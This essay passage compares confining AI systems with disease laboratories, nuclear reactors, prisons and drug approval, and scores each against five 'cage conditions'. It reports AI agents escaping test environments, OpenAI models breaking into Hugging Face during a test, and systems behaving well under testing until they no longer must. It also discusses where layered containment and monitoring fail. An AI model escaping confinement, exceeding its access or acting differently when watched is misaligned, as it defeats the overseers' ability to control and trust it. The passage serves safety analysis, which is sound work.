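Designers of a robot cell don't have to worry about a machine that looks for a way out, or a hazard that multiplies once it has left, but people in other fields do. Disease laboratories hold viruses that spread, and prisons hold people who want to leave. Nuclear engineers have to restrain a reaction that can speed up by itself. Drug regulators decide which products may be sold, rather than confining anything. The five cage conditions, which are the facts about a robot cell that make its fence protective, can serve as a common test for all these fields.

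### A virus in the drains

In August 2007 cattle in Surrey, England, caught foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads easily among cattle, sheep and pigs. The first infected farm was 4.4 kilometres from a site at Pirbright where the Institute for Animal Health studied the virus and the company Merial made vaccine from it. Both had been using the strain that infected the cattle, which experts didn't believe was circulating in nature. In *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, Spratt (2007) found very little doubt that the virus had come from the site.

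A fence with razor wire and intruder detectors surrounded Pirbright. The laboratories kept their air pressure low so that air would flow in, not out, and filtered the air they released. Investigators found no defects in these systems and then suspected the drains. Merial had been growing the virus in thousands of litres of liquid, and disinfected its waste chemically before sending it down a pipe to a second treatment plant. Spratt's group wasn't convinced that the first treatment killed all the virus, so the pipe had to be watertight. The Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) describes cracked pipes, tree roots growing into them and unsealed manholes. The investigators thought virus had probably leaked into the soil, and that construction vehicles had carried the soil along a road past the first farm.

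Nobody proved this. Spratt stressed that no experiment had shown live virus entering the pipe from Merial or contaminating the ground, and that the cause might never be established. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) presents much the same account as settled, which goes further than the investigators did.

The authorities killed the animals on the affected farms and found no more infection within ten kilometres. Five weeks later, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm outside that zone. Cottam, Wadsworth and colleagues (2008), in *Transmission Pathways of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus in the United Kingdom in 2007*, compared the complete genomes of the viruses. The virus on the new farm differed from the one on the first farm at nine positions, whereas in an earlier outbreak, spread from one farm to another had produced 4.5 changes on average.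 They concluded that the virus had probably passed through infected farms that nobody had noticed. Tests on sheep then found a likely link, a farm where the disease had been present for at least two weeks and possibly five. The outbreaks eventually reached eight premises and cost more than £100 million.

In one respect this case is much closer to the refrigerant system than a robot cell is. By September, closing the laboratories wouldn't have stopped the disease, just as switching off the refrigerant system wouldn't recall a recipe that people had already copied. The virus must reach an animal's body to cause harm, but it can travel and multiply first, so nobody could calculate how far beyond the fence it would reach. It also probably left through an exit the designers had provided, in waste that was supposed to be harmless by the time it reached the sewer. An AI's output channel has the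 same weakness if the check on it is unreliable.

The comparison leaves out two differences. The chemists want the file, whereas the laboratory never wanted the virus to leave. The laboratory also knew what it was holding, so it could choose suitable precautions. The Health and Safety Executive sorts organisms into four hazard groups, according to how ill they make people, how easily they spread and whether a treatment exists, and laboratories can match their precautions to the group. The chemists can't do this with a new compound because they don't yet know what it does to people.

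### Safety levels borrowed from biology

Anthropic used the biological comparison in 2023, when it introduced AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels. A system that only plays chess is level 1. Level 3 covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited extent. Higher levels require stricter precautions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put the next level's precautions in place before reaching that level.

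This scheme usefully bases precautions on what a system can do. A chess program is at the lowest level because its abilities are harmless, and it would be there even without a sandbox. But narrow training doesn't guarantee a low level. MegaSyn, a narrowly trained drug-design program, produced 40,000 candidate poisons overnight.

Anthropic warned from the start that its own scheme would have to change quickly, unlike the relatively stable biosafety levels, and it did. Anthropic (2026) calls the February 2026 version a "comprehensive rewrite", which added published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The AI Safety Levels (ASLs) do not appear in any of the main headings of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, although an appendix is called "Notes on ASLs".

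*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* objects to the wider comparison. Biology has many mandatory standards for reporting and tracking disease, and clear standards for handling dangerous organisms, which largely work when people follow them. AI has much less of this, so borrowing the name of a biosafety level doesn't subject a company to the same inspections. Even inspections may not be enough, judging by Pirbright. The government department that licensed and inspected the site also paid for about 65% of the institute's work there. The institute, Merial and the department had spent years discussing whether to replace the old pipes, but hadn't found the money. The Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* quotes Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulations afterwards, as saying that an independent regulator would have acted on Merial's letters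 about the drains.

### Reactors and a limited number of runs

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, based a design for AI confinement on nuclear power plants. He proposed four layers of defence:

1. Design the AI so that its failures are limited. Most commercial reactors use uranium too dilute for a full nuclear explosion.
2. Watch for the moment when the AI turns against its owners, and stop it at once. In a reactor, detectors notice a rise in neutrons and drop in rods that absorb them.
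3. Isolate the AI from the outside world. Reactors have a concrete containment building.
4. Prepare ways to stop an AI that has already escaped. Reactors stand far from large cities, so that the authorities can clear the surrounding area.

A sandbox is only the third layer here. Turchin lists more than 50 measures and thinks that enough independent ones could probably contain an AI of roughly human ability, but not one far beyond it. If four layers each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all four fail together one time in 10,000.

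The failures may well be related. At Fukushima, the pools of spent fuel were inside the reactor building, so the meltdown affected them too. Turchin recognises that, similarly, an AI powerful enough to get through one layer may get through all of them. If there is a 2% chance that a system has some ability that defeats every layer, the overall risk is at least 2%, or 200 times the figure above.

Turchin concludes that confinement will fail eventually, and that people should therefore run a powerful general AI only a limited number of times. If each run has a probability p of catastrophe, and the runs are independent, the chance of getting through n runs safely is:

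P = (1 − p)ⁿ

In his example, the chance of catastrophe on each run, p, is one in 10,000. A thousand runs then have a 90% chance of passing without a catastrophe. With 10,000 runs the chance falls to 37%, and with 100,000 it is about one in 22,000. The robot cell has no such limit on runs, since factory operators expect the fence to work on the millionth weld as well as on the first. A limit would suit a system that answers a few very valuable questions.

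But nobody knows p for a new kind of system, and the number of runs doesn't reflect what people do with the results. Turchin suggests running a general AI once to write a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, but that program could then run for years. Likewise, the refrigerant system could in one run write a recipe that factories follow for decades.

A reactor's electricity is equally safe to use however the reactor was running, so engineers can concentrate on controlling the reaction and containing the radioactive material. They can measure the reaction directly by counting neutrons, but AI has no equally simple measure of how dangerous a system has become. Turchin uses IQ for illustration, but admits that it isn't a good way to compare very different minds.

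### Guards who are less clever than the prisoner

Some defenders of confinement point to prisons, which usually hold their prisoners even though prisoners can be cleverer than their guards and often outnumber them. A wall works without any intelligence, and several weaker guards can restrain one stronger person. With AI, the guards could also be machines.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever system must always defeat a simple barrier. Unlike robots in a cell, prisoners look for gaps in the wall, so prison designers have to assume that the third cage condition (the confined thing doesn't search for weaknesses) is false. A prison is therefore a better comparison than a robot cell for the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026.

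Critics reply that the fair comparison is with the first prison ever built, before builders had learned from escapes. Defenders can answer that developers can try weaker systems first, test the parts separately and use simulations. These steps help, but a capable system might behave well in every test until it no longer has to, just as some inmates behave well until they see a chance to escape.

Weaker guards also miss some kinds of failure. Turchin proposes giving the same task to several different AI systems and having a simple program raise an alarm if one answer differs greatly from the rest. This could catch one system that had turned against its owners. But if three refrigerant systems all lack toxicology data, they may all recommend the same poisonous compound, and the alarm won't go off.

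A bigger difference is that nobody asks prisoners to send out designs for other people to build. A prison can stop a suspicious letter and still do its job, but a chemicals company that stops every file from its AI system has no reason to run the system. If prisoners did design gas heaters for a nearby town, the prison's security would be no reason to trust the heaters.

Prisoners also understand people very well. So if prisons are evidence that confinement can work, the evidence is for confining systems that have a model of humans. It doesn't support keeping an AI ignorant of them.

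### Checking the product and leaving the maker free

Drug approval avoids the problem with the prison comparison because it restricts a product and leaves its inventor free. Before a company may sell a new medicine, a regulator examines the evidence from laboratory tests and trials in patients. The regulator doesn't need to know how the chemist who invented the medicine thinks, because its decision concerns the medicine.

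Drug approval fits the refrigerant system well. Like a medicine, the compound in the file could harm people far away and years later. Approval doesn't depend on where a product was designed, and regulators can withdraw a product if harm appears after it goes on sale. But like other output checks, approval would probably have missed the harm that Freon did to the ozone layer.

Approval also doesn't cover what happens before a product is ready. Designing a medicine doesn't usually put another company's computers at risk, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Rules about what OpenAI may sell wouldn't have prevented that. Unlike a pill, software can also behave differently during a test, as Charles Ofria's self-copying programs did.

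AI companies have borrowed this idea too. In 2023 Anthropic compared its policy with the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on the market. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported in November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. This is control at the point of release, but the company made the decision itself, whereas a drug company has to satisfy an outside regulator.

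Drug approval covers a specific substance, which every later packet should contain. An AI model that passes its tests, however, goes on to produce outputs that nobody has tested. Approving the refrigerant system once would therefore be a bit like approving a chemist. Somebody would have to approve each compound to provide the protection that drug approval gives patients.

### How the comparisons score

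The table applies the five cage conditions to each arrangement, with the refrigerant system in the last row.

| Arrangement | Does harm need contact? | Can engineers calculate its reach? | Is it free of any search for gaps? | Can work go on with nobody inside? | Is what leaves harmless or checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disease laboratory | Yes, but the virus can spread first | No | Yes | No | Only if the waste treatment works |
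| Nuclear reactor | Partly; radioactive material can drift | Roughly | Yes | Yes, in the reactor core | Yes, for electricity |
| Prison | Mostly | Roughly | No | No | Yes, if staff check it |
| Product approval | Not required | Not required | Usually, for the product | No enclosure | Yes; this is the whole method |
| Refrigerant system | No | No | Depends on what it can do | Yes | Only if the company checks it |

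The number of matches doesn't matter much, because one critical difference can make an analogy fail. The refrigerant system's main danger is in the file that leaves the enclosure. Product approval is the closest match, even though it isn't a kind of confinement, because it is the only arrangement here whose whole purpose is to deal with danger in what gets released. If the developers let the system write and run its own programs, prison becomes the better guide to the enclosure, but they would still need to check the compounds.

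### Are any of these analogies worth using?

In 2024 Matthew Barnett objected to most of the analogies used in arguments about AI risk. He thought they were fine for explaining an idea or showing that something is possible, but that people kept mistaking them for evidence. An analogy can make people think they have a detailed model of how AI will behave when nobody has one. People also choose analogies selectively. Barnett's example was a comparison between training an AI and raising a chimpanzee, which may attack its owner as an adult. He asked why people don't compare it to raising a golden retriever. He wanted people to argue about AI directly.

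Much of this applies to the robot cell. Someone can choose a fence as the analogy to reassure people or a virus to alarm them, but neither choice is evidence about a sandbox.

Barnett's objection can be partly answered. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, which refers readers to the objection, explains that an argument by analogy needs the two things to be similar in the relevant ways. The objection is strongest when nobody specifies those ways. The five cage conditions list them, and each can be checked against a particular AI system. For example, whether the refrigerant system can run its own programs does not depend on any fact about robot cells. Used this way, the analogy supplies questions, and the evidence has to come from the AI system itself. Comparing several rival analogies also makes it harder to choose only the convenient one.

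The answer doesn't cover everything in Barnett's objection. He allowed that examples can support an estimate of how often something happens if somebody searches for all the relevant cases rather than picking the ones that suit them. Nobody has made such a list for confinement. It would have to include quarantine stations, bank vaults, zoos and many others, and people would disagree about which of them belonged. So the record of fences, laboratories, reactors and prisons can't provide a probability that a sandbox will hold.
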